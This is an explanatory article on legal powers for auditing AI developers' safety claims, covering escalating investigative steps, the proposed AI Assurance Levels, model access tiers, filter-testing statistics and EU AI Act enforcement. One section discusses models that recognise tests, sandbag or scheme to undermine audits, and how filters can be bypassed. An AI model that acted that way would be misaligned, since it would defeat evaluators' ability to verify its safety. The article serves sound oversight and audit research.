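# Graduated investigative powers for bodies that audit AI developers' safety claims

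## What graduated investigative powers are and why AI safety claims are hard to check

Graduated investigative powers are legal powers that let an oversight body move from less intrusive to more intrusive ways of finding facts. The body may be a public authority or a private auditor acting under a law. In AI regulation, it checks safety claims, which are a developer's statements about a model's dangers, the safeguards around the model and the developer's own safety practice. The developer is the company that trains the model, and most of the evidence for its claims is on its own computers.

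The powers that legislators have created or proposed for this purpose fall roughly into five steps: record review, compelled disclosure, directed test, commissioned investigation and inspection. An invented example shows how they differ. A developer announces that its safeguard, a filter on users' prompts and the model's answers, blocks at least 99% of requests for help breaking into computer networks.

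### One claim at five steps

Record review means reading what the developer has published or must already keep or file. Suppose the developer claims in a published safety report that 1,984 of 2,000 requests, or 99.2%, were blocked. The oversight body can check whether the class of requests has a usable definition, whether the arithmetic is correct and whether the tested model is the one on sale. It may notice that all 2,000 requests were in English, or that the test is three months older than the current version, but it cannot detect a result that the developer left out.

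Compelled disclosure is a binding demand for further documents, data or explanations. Here the body could ask for every request, every answer and the rule graders used to count an answer as blocked. Suppose the files show that staff sent 2,400 requests and dropped 400 as ambiguous, and that the filter had blocked only 340 of those 400. Including the dropped requests lowers the block rate to 96.8%. The body has found a serious problem without running any tests, but only because somebody at the company kept the discarded results.

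In a directed test, the developer must run a test or demonstration, or allow one, on the oversight body's terms. The body can now write its own requests, including ones in other languages or spread over a long conversation, and try them on the current version. Even if the filter blocks every request the body draws at random from the class, the body needs 299 requests to rule out, at 95% confidence, a true block rate below 99%. A score of 990 out of 1,000 does not confirm a rate of at least 99%, because it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 98.2% to 99.5%. Attackers also do not choose their requests at random. If each wording has an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tries 100 has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so the filter may offer less protection than it seems to even when the developer's claim is true.

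A commissioned investigation is an examination by independent technical experts whom the oversight body appoints or approves. With enough access to the model, they could read the filter's code and compare the test requests with the filter's training data. If several hundred of the test requests had also been used to train the filter, the 99.2% would partly measure how well it had memorized them. The experts might also work out why particular requests get through and use that to predict failures that no test has yet produced.

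Inspection powers let officials enter the developer's premises or systems, copy records and question staff. Officials could compare the settings of the live service with those used in the test and discover that the filter is off for a group of large business customers. An engineer might tell them that she had warned her managers about the 400 dropped requests. Inspection adds little to the statistical estimate, but it can show whether the developer handed over everything it had and who knew about anything it withheld.

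These steps are a way of comparing cases, not a legal standard. Legislators skip some and reorder others. Business Companion's *Investigatory powers of consumer law enforcers* (2015), a guide for British firms, lists several of them under one schedule of a statute. Officials can demand information from a trader without visiting, pose as customers to make a test purchase, or enter the premises, usually on two working days' written notice. In other fields, a visit without notice may be a business's first contact with its regulator. The order of the steps from least to most intrusive isn't fixed either. A developer might well prefer a day of officials in its offices to a month of outside experts with access to its model's weights, the learned numbers that define the model.

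### What a legal power has to settle

An oversight body needs separate authority for each investigative step, since a right to demand documents does not include a right to enter a server room. New Zealand officials check draft laws against the Legislation Design and Advisory Committee's *Legislation Guidelines* (2021), which require a separate justification for every search power, and a stronger justification and stronger safeguards for more intrusive powers. The committee notes that a "search" may include requiring a company to disclose information about its customers or a person to answer questions, as well as entering a building. Compelled disclosure and inspection may therefore raise the same constitutional objection to different degrees.

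The committee wants the people who hold these powers to have more expertise and be more accountable as the powers grow more invasive. Bright Law's *Coercive Information-gathering Powers of Government Agencies*, a summary of recommended practice in Australia, likewise reserves such powers for sufficiently senior and experienced officers. Few people have both seniority and technical skill, but the law can allow for this. The Australian Attorney-General's Department, in *Monitoring and Investigation powers*, describes standard provisions that let outsiders assist an authorised official, for example to access electronic data. The outsider works under the official's direction, and the official is responsible for what the outsider does.

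The trigger is the fact or finding that allows or obliges the body to take the next step, and the Australian provisions contain two. For a monitoring warrant, the issuing officer, normally a magistrate, must be satisfied that access to the premises is reasonably necessary to determine compliance, but no suspicion of an offence is required. An investigation warrant requires reasonable grounds for suspecting that evidence of a breach is on the premises or will be there within 72 hours, and it includes the power to search for and seize that evidence. New Zealand's guidelines similarly distinguish between regulatory inspection, where suspicion is not always necessary, and law enforcement, where it is. The law firm Freehills, in *Coercive information gathering powers*, argued to an Australian inquiry that an agency should need "a belief based on reasonable grounds" before it issues even a notice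 demanding information.

A monitoring trigger would let the oversight body test the filter simply because the developer had made the 99% claim. An investigation trigger would require it to first find a reason to doubt the claim in the developer's records, a leak or an accident.

The law must also specify who is subject to the body's powers. A power that applies only to the developer would not reach a contractor that built the filter, a cloud company that stores the logs, or an engineer who ran the test and has since moved to a competitor.

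The consequences of refusing an investigator's demand vary. American agencies often demand documents or testimony by administrative subpoena, an order that the agency issues itself. A U.S. Department of Justice report on these subpoenas distinguishes statutes that have the agency seek enforcement in a district court from statutes with no identified enforcement mechanism. Under the second kind, a developer could presumably refuse to comply. Australian officials have a similar but smaller problem, because the standard provisions don't let them use force against property, such as a locked cabinet, unless a particular Act adds that power. Some refusals are also lawful. New Zealand's guidelines ask legislators to state openly whether a new power overrides the privilege against self-incrimination, and to respect the confidentiality of legal advice.

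Investigations cost both the oversight body and the firm money. Freehills asked agencies to weigh a firm's likely compliance costs before issuing a notice, which might demand, for example, a search of old backup tapes. Outside experts cost far more. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries and recommends funding AI safety institutes and external auditors through a mix of public money and industry fees. It also warns that private auditors do poor work when they share conflicts of interest with the firms they audit, which is a reason to let the oversight body choose the expert even when the developer pays.

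The last issue is protecting secrets, which AI makes difficult. The best evidence against the 99% claim is a list of requests that get past the filter, but anyone who obtained that list could use it to bypass the filter. Legislators must therefore decide who may see such material and with whom it may be shared. Freehills describes a dispute after the collapse of the Australian insurer HIH, in which the High Court let the prudential regulator use evidence from a royal commission in its own disqualification proceedings. Other agencies have faced limits on such reuse. A developer that cannot predict which authority will end up with its documents has a reason to contest every demand.

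### The theory of escalation

The usual argument for starting with mild measures comes from research on enforcement. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) argues that firms, and the individuals inside them, have mixed motives. It was responding to a long dispute over whether firms obey only under threat or can be persuaded. According to the book, calculating firms will take advantage of a regulator that only persuades, but one that mostly punishes will insult well-meaning firms and teach the whole industry to fight through lawyers and loopholes.

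Their answer draws on work by the political scientist John Scholz, who used game theory to model regulation as a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. When the game is repeated, a strategy called tit-for-tat does well. The regulator cooperates at first, punishes the firm when it cheats, and cooperates again as soon as the firm complies.

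Ayres and Braithwaite added a pyramid of penalties to this. In their example, the regulator begins with persuasion, then sends a warning letter, imposes civil fines, prosecutes, suspends the firm's licence and finally revokes it. Most cases should end near the bottom. The middle layers matter because a regulator whose only penalty is revocation can hardly ever use it, and firms know that. In *Responsive regulation*, a later summary on his website, Braithwaite writes that regulators motivate firms to solve problems cooperatively at the base of the pyramid by signalling that they can escalate.

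The pyramid ranks sanctions. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement*, a later article on the model, describes such pyramids as "sanction ladders" with coercion as the last resort. Investigative powers can also be ranked, but they are ways of finding facts, and a body can escalate its investigation without escalating sanctions, or the reverse. It may fine a developer based on a filed document, or carry out a full inspection and find nothing wrong. *Really responsive regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) mentions detection and enforcement as separate matters for which a regulator needs a strategy. Lawmakers often separate them too. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) treats the investigative powers of European authorities separately from the recalls, market restrictions and fines available once those authorities have identified an infringement. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (3)*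 (2020) warns against treating every form of regulatory escalation as an application of Ayres and Braithwaite's theory, and that warning applies to graduated investigative powers.

A regulator moves up the pyramid of sanctions because a firm has behaved badly, but it may need to move up the ladder of investigation because it still does not know whether a claim is true. Even an honest and helpful developer can make a claim that nobody can verify without a commissioned investigation. If the law treats such an investigation as a mark of disgrace, the oversight body will be reluctant to order one.

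### The case for climbing step by step, and the case against

A body that starts with its lowest-level powers can screen many claims cheaply and save its experts for the doubtful ones. One official can read twenty safety reports in the time a team of experts needs to examine one filter. Proportionality is another reason to start with these powers. Under the New Zealand guidelines, a legislator should grant a new search power only if other means cannot achieve the objective, and under the Australian recommendations, agencies should consider alternatives before they use coercion.

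The argument from cooperation rests on fieldwork in which Braithwaite and his co-workers watched inspections of nursing homes and coal mines. The 1992 book reports that inspectors who arrived as friendly persuaders got far more information than those who arrived like tough law enforcers. Managers would take an inspector aside, name a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix, and point to the files that documented it. Because this evidence concerns finding facts as well as punishing, it is more relevant to investigative powers than the pyramid itself. However, a nurse or a mine manager could see the hazard directly, whereas the people willing to talk at an AI developer may not know how often the filter fails.

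The first drawback of gradual escalation is delay. Every step involves a notice, a period for reply and perhaps a dispute about scope. The political scientists Langbein and Kerwin found that a rational firm will often hold out, even where compliance would cost little, if it can negotiate a better deal and loses nothing by waiting. Ayres and Braithwaite, who discuss this finding, propose making penalties rise with resistance. That can deter stalling, but it cannot make up for months already lost, during which the developer may have replaced the model under investigation.

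Each step also warns the developer of the next. A developer can infer what the oversight body suspects when it demands the records of one particular test, and someone can change a filter's settings well within two working days. New Zealand's guidelines accept inspections without notice when nothing else will effectively ensure that a business keeps to the standards, and give restaurants as the example. Such inspections also seem appropriate for a safeguard that an engineer can switch on for a visit.

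The strongest objection concerns the lowest powers. Record review and much of compelled disclosure depend on documents that the developer wrote. If regulators need grounds for suspicion before using stronger powers, a developer that never recorded its bad results may never arouse any. Braithwaite's presumption is that regulators try the lower strategies "until they fail". Regulators can see when a sanction has failed, because the firm goes on breaking the rule. They can't see when a record review has failed, because a false but tidy report satisfies the official who reads it just as a true one would.

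This counts against a rigid order, but it doesn't require every body to begin with an inspection. A legislator can allow some directed tests without suspicion, on the model of the Australian monitoring warrant, and can let the body skip steps when evidence might disappear. Employees who are free to report problems can prompt the body to act without it having to rely on the company's paperwork. Braithwaite describes the choice of strategy as deliberative and flexible, and the preference for the lower levels as a presumption.

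### Why AI evidence strains the ladder

The developer holds almost all the evidence. Stein and colleagues describe a perennial problem in auditing, where the auditor must obtain information that the audited firm controls and then verify the firm's claims. The problem is acute in AI because outsiders have so little other information to compare with what the developer gives them. *Regulating AI Agents* concludes that supervision in the European Union falls almost entirely to public authorities because public information on general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks) is limited.

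Some of the evidence takes rare skill to assess. An official can follow a chain of emails without special training, but few people can judge whether a filter's training data contaminated its test. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies are more heavily involved in auditing where the information is sensitive, verification is costly, and the risks are uncertain and could fall on outsiders. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical evaluations, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. They estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the European Union or the United States might need hundreds of staff, but call this a first, rough approximation. Their comparison describes how existing regimes divide the work and doesn't measure which division works best. Still, a body without skilled staff may be unable to use a power of commissioned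 investigation or inspection, even if the law grants it.

The system under investigation also changes. A developer can retrain the model, adjust the filter or alter the hidden instructions that the model receives with each request, any of which may change the block rate. A finding about the March version is therefore weak evidence about the June version. The oversight body has to secure either a copy of the version it tested or the right to test again after each substantial change.

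Finally, a test can miss what a model can do. When a tester fails to get a dangerous answer, the model may be unable to give one, or the tester may have used the wrong wording, too few attempts or the wrong software tools. The model may also recognise the test and behave differently. A successful attack on the filter proves that the attack is possible, but even a thousand failed attacks do not show that a more skilful attacker would fail. Most safety claims rest on failed attacks, so a developer can pass a directed test in good faith with a safeguard that does not work.

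## Access to the model: the proposed AI Assurance Levels

An investigator's findings about a safeguard depend on what the developer hands over. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts audits of the most capable models into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The level indicates how far readers can rely on the auditor's conclusion and what the auditor took on trust. At AAL-1 the auditor relies heavily on the developer's word, while at AAL-4 the auditor assumes that the developer will cheat if it can. The levels describe access but give nobody a legal right to it. Several of the paper's more than 40 authors work for organisations that assess AI models and would gain work if developers adopted the proposal.

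### What each kind of access reveals

With black-box access, an auditor sends requests to the model and studies the answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this as the minimum for an informative audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system and lets the auditor devise new tests without understanding the model's internals. The paper also says the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, but this is true only if the auditor gets the same configuration as customers and the model responds to both in the same way.

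An auditor with black-box access can't examine the parts of a system separately. When a request for help breaking into a network fails, a filter may have blocked it or the model may have refused. A developer can help by switching the filter off or by supplying a "helpful-only" version of the model that does not refuse. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count both as black-box access and say they give a better idea of the most a model can do. Even then, the auditor learns only how the model responds to the requests that somebody thought to send.

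Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the model's activations (the numbers its network computes while it works) or the probability it gives to each possible next word. The probabilities can reveal near misses. For example, a model might refuse a request after giving a 5% probability to a word that would have started a harmful answer. An auditor with black-box access who tried the request once would see only the refusal, but one with grey-box access would see that roughly one attempt in twenty might go wrong. Grey-box access normally excludes retraining the model and computing its gradients, which show how small changes to the input would alter the output.

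White-box access lets auditors inspect a model's weights, activations and gradients, and fine-tune the model, which means retraining it on new examples. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) explain in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors can use gradients to search for failures systematically and find some that human testers would almost certainly miss. They can also use fine-tuning to check whether a harmful ability that the developer tried to train away is still there, since a small number of examples may bring it back.

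White-box access can also provide evidence that a failure is absent. In one of the paper's examples, an auditor wants to know whether a model flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics. With black-box tests, the auditor can only collect conversations in which the model didn't do this. If a classifier using the model's internal states cannot distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, the auditor has stronger evidence that the model won't treat them differently. These methods are still imperfect, and Casper and colleagues call scaling up thorough analysis an open challenge.

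Even with complete access to the weights, an auditor would not be able to tell that the developer's staff had dropped 400 ambiguous requests from the 99% test. To find that out, the auditor needs what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, which covers documents, training data, code and the results of internal tests.

In January 2024, when Casper and colleagues made this case, the voluntary outside audits of leading systems had, as far as the public knew, used black-box access and little documentation. While lobbying on the EU's draft AI Act in 2021, Google had claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Later researchers largely accept that auditors need more than black-box access and try to specify how much more. But at the end of 2025, according to Brundage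 and colleagues, most evaluators still had only black-box access, and grey-box and white-box access remained very limited.

Charnock and colleagues treat access to the model, information about it and time as separate factors in an audit. An auditor with the weights and four days may well find less than one with partial access and two months. They report that two evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper proposes three access levels, from black-box access with minimal information, which might suit a minor update, to white-box access with comprehensive information for a model with a step change in capabilities. Charnock and colleagues believe that these levels match the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, though a match would not settle what EU law can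 compel. Stephen Casper co-wrote this paper, the 2024 paper and *Frontier AI Auditing*, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent papers would be.

The labels are also imprecise. The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* gives a model's written reasoning and its logits (the raw scores behind the word probabilities) as examples of grey-box access, yet the "black-box" access at AAL-1 includes both. Casper and colleagues put fine-tuning under white-box access, but Brundage and colleagues put it under outside-the-box access. A contract or statute should therefore list the items the developer must provide, because a promise of "grey-box access" would invite a dispute.

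### The 99% claim in numbers

Suppose an auditor with black-box access tests the claim that the filter blocks at least 99% of requests for help breaking into networks, and no request gets through. If the true failure rate were 1%, the filter would have a 0.99ⁿ chance of blocking n independent requests in a row. That chance first drops below 5% at n = 299, so after 299 clean results the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. If one request gets through, the auditor needs 473 requests in total to reach the same conclusion. Supporting a claim of 99.9% with the same confidence takes 2,995 requests, even with no failures.

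Casper and colleagues point out that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. The calculation above assumes that the requests are independent. If the auditor writes 30 templates and makes about ten small variations of each, the results may provide little more evidence than 30 independent tests, and 30 tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 9.5%.

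It also assumes that future requests will resemble the test requests, but hostile users have a strong reason to send different ones. Suppose one wording in 10,000 always gets through and the filter blocks all the others. The developer's claim is then true by a wide margin, and an auditor who draws 299 wordings at random has a 97% chance of missing the bad one. An attacker who finds it can get past the filter every time and share it with others. The auditor therefore has to search for the worst wording as well as estimate the average failure rate, and gradients make that search much more efficient.

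The system must also stay the same during the test. If the developer updates the filter after the first 150 requests, the auditor has only 149 clean results for the new version, enough to rule out failure rates above about 2%. Brundage and colleagues report that models have changed during evaluations, and that some providers, when overloaded, have substituted weaker models without notice.

### Models that recognise a test

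The calculation fails in a different way if the model behaves better when it recognises a test, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in official emissions tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model with this awareness could refuse requests it would normally answer, or it could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging.

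Suppose the model recognises a share r of the auditor's requests as tests and always behaves well on those, but on all other requests a harmful answer reaches the user at rate p. The auditor will observe a failure rate of (1 − r) × p. If r is 90%, 299 clean results show only that a tenth of p is below 1%, so ordinary users could face a failure rate of almost 10%. More tests of the same kind would lower that 10% limit, but the auditor cannot calculate it without knowing r, which black-box results do not reveal.

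Auditors could read the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Charnock and colleagues say that this can help an auditor distinguish a refusal or apparent underperformance from a real lack of ability, and can expose dangerous reasoning. But Casper and colleagues report that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to reflect their actual reasoning. A remark such as "this looks like a test" is therefore useful evidence, but its absence proves little. If the model makes such remarks in 30 of 299 conversations, the auditor can discard those and recalculate with the other 269. This raises the limit only slightly, to 1.1%, but the remaining conversations may still include tests that the model recognised without mentioning it.

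Evaluators have seldom had even this much access. According to Brundage and colleagues, the few pilots that included chains of thought tended to share fixed examples instead of the reasoning behind every answer. Companies also often declined to rule out training on the evaluation data, which could teach later models what the tests look like. The paper recommends that developers commit not to view, keep or train on an auditor's tests without consent. It also suggests planting identifiable data in the tests so that auditors can detect whether a model was trained on them.

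These measures keep the tests secret, but a model may still recognise an artificial situation that it has never seen before. The paper therefore also expects auditors to use the model's internals to look for sandbagging from AAL-2 upwards. In January 2026 it estimated that AI systems were at least a few months away from being able to scheme in very sophisticated ways to undermine an audit. That minimum has now passed, and the paper says that auditors will eventually need techniques that can rule out deception by a machine as well as by a company.

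### The four levels

AAL-1, or limited assurance, covers one system. The auditor gets an interface to several versions of the model and can switch the filters on and off. The developer provides an overview of its safeguards, an organisation chart, and signed statements about matters such as training. The auditor runs private tests, makes a limited attempt to break the safeguards and interviews key staff. These checks can uncover dangerous abilities that standard methods bring out, as well as glaring gaps between policy and documentation. The paper's sample conclusion is that in three weeks of testing, the auditor "found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". In the filter example, the auditor could find wordings that get past the filter but would probably accept the developer's account of how it chose its 2,000 requests.

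At AAL-2 (moderate assurance), the auditor draws conclusions mainly from direct evidence. The auditor has grey-box access to the model and can remove and examine every safeguard. The developer provides samples of its training and testing logs, records of how it used its computing power, past incidents, and its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. The auditor repeats some of the developer's evaluations, compares written policy with what staff describe in interviews, and checks statistically that the audited model is the one customers use. An auditor who repeated the 99% test from the original files could discover the 400 dropped requests. The auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody at the company is actively lying, so they could miss a hidden model or a careful fraud.

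AAL-3, high assurance, removes most limits on what the auditor may see. Several accredited auditors have white-box access to all models, can interview all relevant staff and can continuously read internal messages about safety. They review major training runs and releases as they happen, while automated monitoring checks for changes in the models' behaviour. If the developer altered the filter, the certification would automatically be downgraded until someone reviewed the change. The auditors can claim that their conclusion is highly likely to be true. The authors expect them to detect most concealment, but not a scheme that has compromised the monitoring equipment.

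AAL-4, very high assurance, borrows from the verification of arms control treaties. Separate teams, chosen independently, inspect facilities at short notice and interview staff. Tamper-evident logs record what the hardware does, and the auditors take some chips apart to look for tampering. They also offer rewards to employees who report computing power the company has not accounted for. Proposed uses include verifying an agreement between the United States and China on basic safety standards. According to the proposal, no verification regime provides absolute guarantees, even at this level.

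| Level | Duration | Rough cost | Feasibility, as seen in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable now; early pilots done |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, given investment in methods and in protecting trade secrets |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 |
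| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 |

The paper describes its cost estimates as very uncertain. Its dates for the two highest levels assume that significant investment begins soon, and it describes AAL-3 as at least very difficult today and AAL-4 as infeasible. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI (general-purpose models no more than a year behind the best) and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. One of the first AAL-1 audits, according to the paper, was a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

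The higher levels cover the whole company because an auditor could correctly confirm the 99% figure for the public service and still miss other dangers. A developer may keep dozens of models and variants, including internal ones with fewer safeguards than the public product. It may change a filter's threshold after the audit, or combine individually safe components into an unsafe product. It may also protect its weights poorly, and a thief who copies them can run the model without any filter.

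### Precedents and the auditor's independence

The proposal draws on several established kinds of inspection. It borrows the practice of testing at several stages from food safety, so that one test may catch what another missed. It also borrows a lesson from penetration testing, in which companies hire experts to break into their networks, that creative attacks uncover weaknesses that checklists overlook.

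Two of the precedents are warnings. Boeing came to certify 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX itself, under authority delegated by the American aviation regulator. In internal surveys, 39% of the employees who were supposed to represent the regulator perceived undue pressure from management. Two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. The auditing firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for advising it, which gave the firm a strong reason to keep Enron happy.

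Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to hold no direct shares in the developer, to disclose other financial ties, and to observe a waiting period when they move between auditing and industry. They also say payment must not depend on the audit's result. Even then, they argue, an auditor who wants to be hired again may go easy on the client. They list other ways to fund audits, including payment by insurers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry, but recommend none because there is little evidence on how well these work. At AAL-3, however, they require someone other than the developer to pay. Other professions treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Brundage and colleagues concede that AI may need a higher threshold because there are so few frontier developers to audit.

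They also prefer private auditors under public oversight to government auditors, arguing that governments struggle to hire and keep specialists and that spreading the work limits how much power over AI any single institution holds. Stein and colleagues want public bodies directly involved in tests of a model's internals, and would leave only governance audits, security audits and black-box tests largely to a private market. The two papers disagree most about the tests that require the most sensitive access. Boeing and Enron show what can go wrong when an examiner depends on the firm it examines. That is a reason to involve public bodies in those tests, at least until someone shows that another way of paying private auditors works.

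### Objections and replies

Developers worry most about theft. Weights are valuable and easy to copy, and so is an auditor's list of requests that get past a filter. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators can work out details of a model's architecture from grey-box data alone. The usual reply is that auditors can examine a model without taking it away. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any test on the weights through an interface that prevents copying. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) also lists this as a separate level. Auditors can also work at the developer's premises under confidentiality agreements. Casper and colleagues argue that a developer's own employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, since AI companies constantly recruit from one another.

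The reply is stronger for supervised work on the premises than for remote access. Designing an interface that is both flexible and secure is still an open research problem, because some seemingly harmless outputs would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that keeps the model secret from the evaluator and the tests secret from the developer, but only on small models not in commercial use.

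The costs in the table exclude the time the developer's staff spend preparing documents and supervising access. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard protocols, which would shorten negotiations, and a single liaison officer. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to make audits cheaper but admit that rising stakes may cancel the savings. They acknowledge that voluntary auditing puts the developers who pay for it at a disadvantage, so they argue for wide participation.

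Money cannot quickly solve the shortage of auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist organisations employ only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI safety evaluation. METR has roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20, while the UK AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff. The paper's remedies include accreditation, teams that combine large accounting firms with small specialist groups, and extra training for academic researchers. Brundage and colleagues think the field could probably provide broad coverage at the lower levels but could not immediately meet universal demand for the highest. The shortage also makes independence harder to achieve, because many people with the right skills own shares in AI companies. The paper would allow recent employees of these companies to work as subcontractors on narrow technical tasks if they disclose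 their interests.

Audits could also make people trust a developer more than the evidence justifies. The public tends to believe that a financial audit rules out fraud, which is more than financial auditors promise. A developer could similarly advertise an AAL-1 audit as proof of safety, even though the paper acknowledges that AAL-1 would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards. The proposal would require every report to state its level, its exclusions and the conditions under which its conclusion holds. These details would help careful readers but may not help a customer who sees only the word "audited". The paper also proposes an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies.

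### Access by consent

At AAL-3, auditors would have "authority to examine any system, process, or decision", but only under a contract that the developer could refuse to sign or renew. Brundage and colleagues write that access today is also at the developer's discretion, usually under confidential contracts, and that evaluators may soften their criticism to avoid losing it. The proposed auditor of auditors would have power over the auditing firms but not the developers. The paper also urges governments to require audits before they buy AI systems for uses such as health and defence, which would put pressure on companies that want government customers but not on a company with no product to sell. It discusses a general legal duty to undergo audits but does not recommend a specific version.

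If a developer withholds a record without a good reason, the auditor assumes the worst and says so in the report, as financial auditors do. An oversight body with the power to compel disclosure could order the developer to produce it. The levels therefore help describe how deep a commissioned investigation should go, but a legislature still has to create the right to carry it out.

The paper's proposed triggers for review are more directly useful to legislators. It proposes new reviews after events such as a major training run, a new release or a serious incident, and continuous monitoring of features that change more often than these events occur. A statute could adopt these events as triggers that require no suspicion, like the trigger for the Australian monitoring warrant.

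## The EU AI Act: powers over general-purpose models

Auditors who work under contract have to accept whatever access a developer offers, but the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union (EU), has been able to demand access to general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. On that date it gained powers to enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, against the developers of these models. The American law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) lists the powers to request information and documents, access models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines. Article 88 of the Act gives these powers to the Commission rather than national authorities, and the Commission exercises them through its AI Office.

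The Act places the heaviest duties on developers whose models carry "systemic risk", in practice the most capable models. According to Nemko Digital, a certification business, these developers must assess and reduce the risks, evaluate their models, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act sets no minimum block rate for a filter, but a developer that relies on a filter to stop its model helping attackers needs evidence that the filter works, and the AI Office can ask to see it. Suppose the developer with the 99% claim sells its model in the EU and the model carries systemic risk.

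### Complaints, alerts and demands for information

The European Commission's online edition of the Act sets out the steps in order: Article 90 covers alerts, Article 91 information, Article 92 evaluations and Article 93 corrective measures. Article 89 precedes these and lets companies that build products on a model complain that its developer has broken the Act. A legal commentary on Mondaq notes that a well-supported complaint can give the AI Office the factual basis for an inquiry.

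In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the European Commission (2026) announced a channel for such complaints and a secure reporting tool for people who work with developers. The engineer who warned her managers about the 400 dropped requests could use that tool. The complaint form for the general public covers only certain AI systems, so an outsider who doubts a claim about a model has no form designed for this.

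The scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, may issue a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. Under the voting rule reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), an alert needs at least a simple majority of the members, which is 31 votes. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons, and it can include information that the panel gathered on its own initiative. A panel member who had found a way past the filter in her own laboratory could therefore start the process without documents from the developer. The Commission may then use any of its powers over general-purpose models, but it doesn't have to.

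Under Article 91 the Commission can demand the documentation that the Act obliges developers to keep, and any additional information necessary to assess compliance. It does not have to suspect a breach first. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The developer's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible for what they send. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its own work.

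Most leading developers have signed the Commission's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary way of meeting the Act's duties. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that under the Commission's guidelines signatories receive more trust, while other developers can expect more requests and more detailed questions. A signature is weak evidence that a particular claim is true, so this policy saves effort but risks missing a signatory's mistakes.

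### Two triggers for an evaluation

Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model to assess whether the developer complies with the Act, if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after a qualified alert. In both cases the Office must first consult the AI Board, made up of member state representatives, but it doesn't need the Board's consent.

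Christoph describes the Commission's powers as designed to escalate in sequence, which is true of evaluations to assess compliance because they presuppose at least one request for information. Investigations of systemic risk have no such condition, so the AI Office can test the most capable models without requesting information first. The Act's words "in particular" also imply that an alert is the typical reason for such an investigation but not the only permissible one.

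Officials who received 2,000 well-documented requests and an accurate calculation of 99.2% might see no gap in the paperwork. They could still test the filter by investigating the risk of cyberattacks, which does not require them to find a gap first. For a general-purpose model outside the systemic-risk class, they would have to find one before testing.

The AI Office may, but need not, hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before each request for information, access or corrective measures. Before a request for access, the dialogue can cover internal testing, safeguards and other procedures. The European Commission's guidance page *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls a similar practice, technical compliance dialogues, the AI Office's "first tool of choice". The Office held these dialogues for a year before its formal powers began. It intends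 to continue them and to use its powers where dialogue is not enough. This approach is close to the cooperative base of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, but it also gives a developer time to adjust a filter before anyone tests it.

### Access to the model

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the detailed rules for evaluations and fines that the Act required the Commission to adopt. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the powers took effect.

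Article 92 mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The regulation is much more specific. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, its source code, internal access, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is answering. It can also ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have, and the list is not exhaustive. These powers include what auditors call white-box access and go beyond it, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

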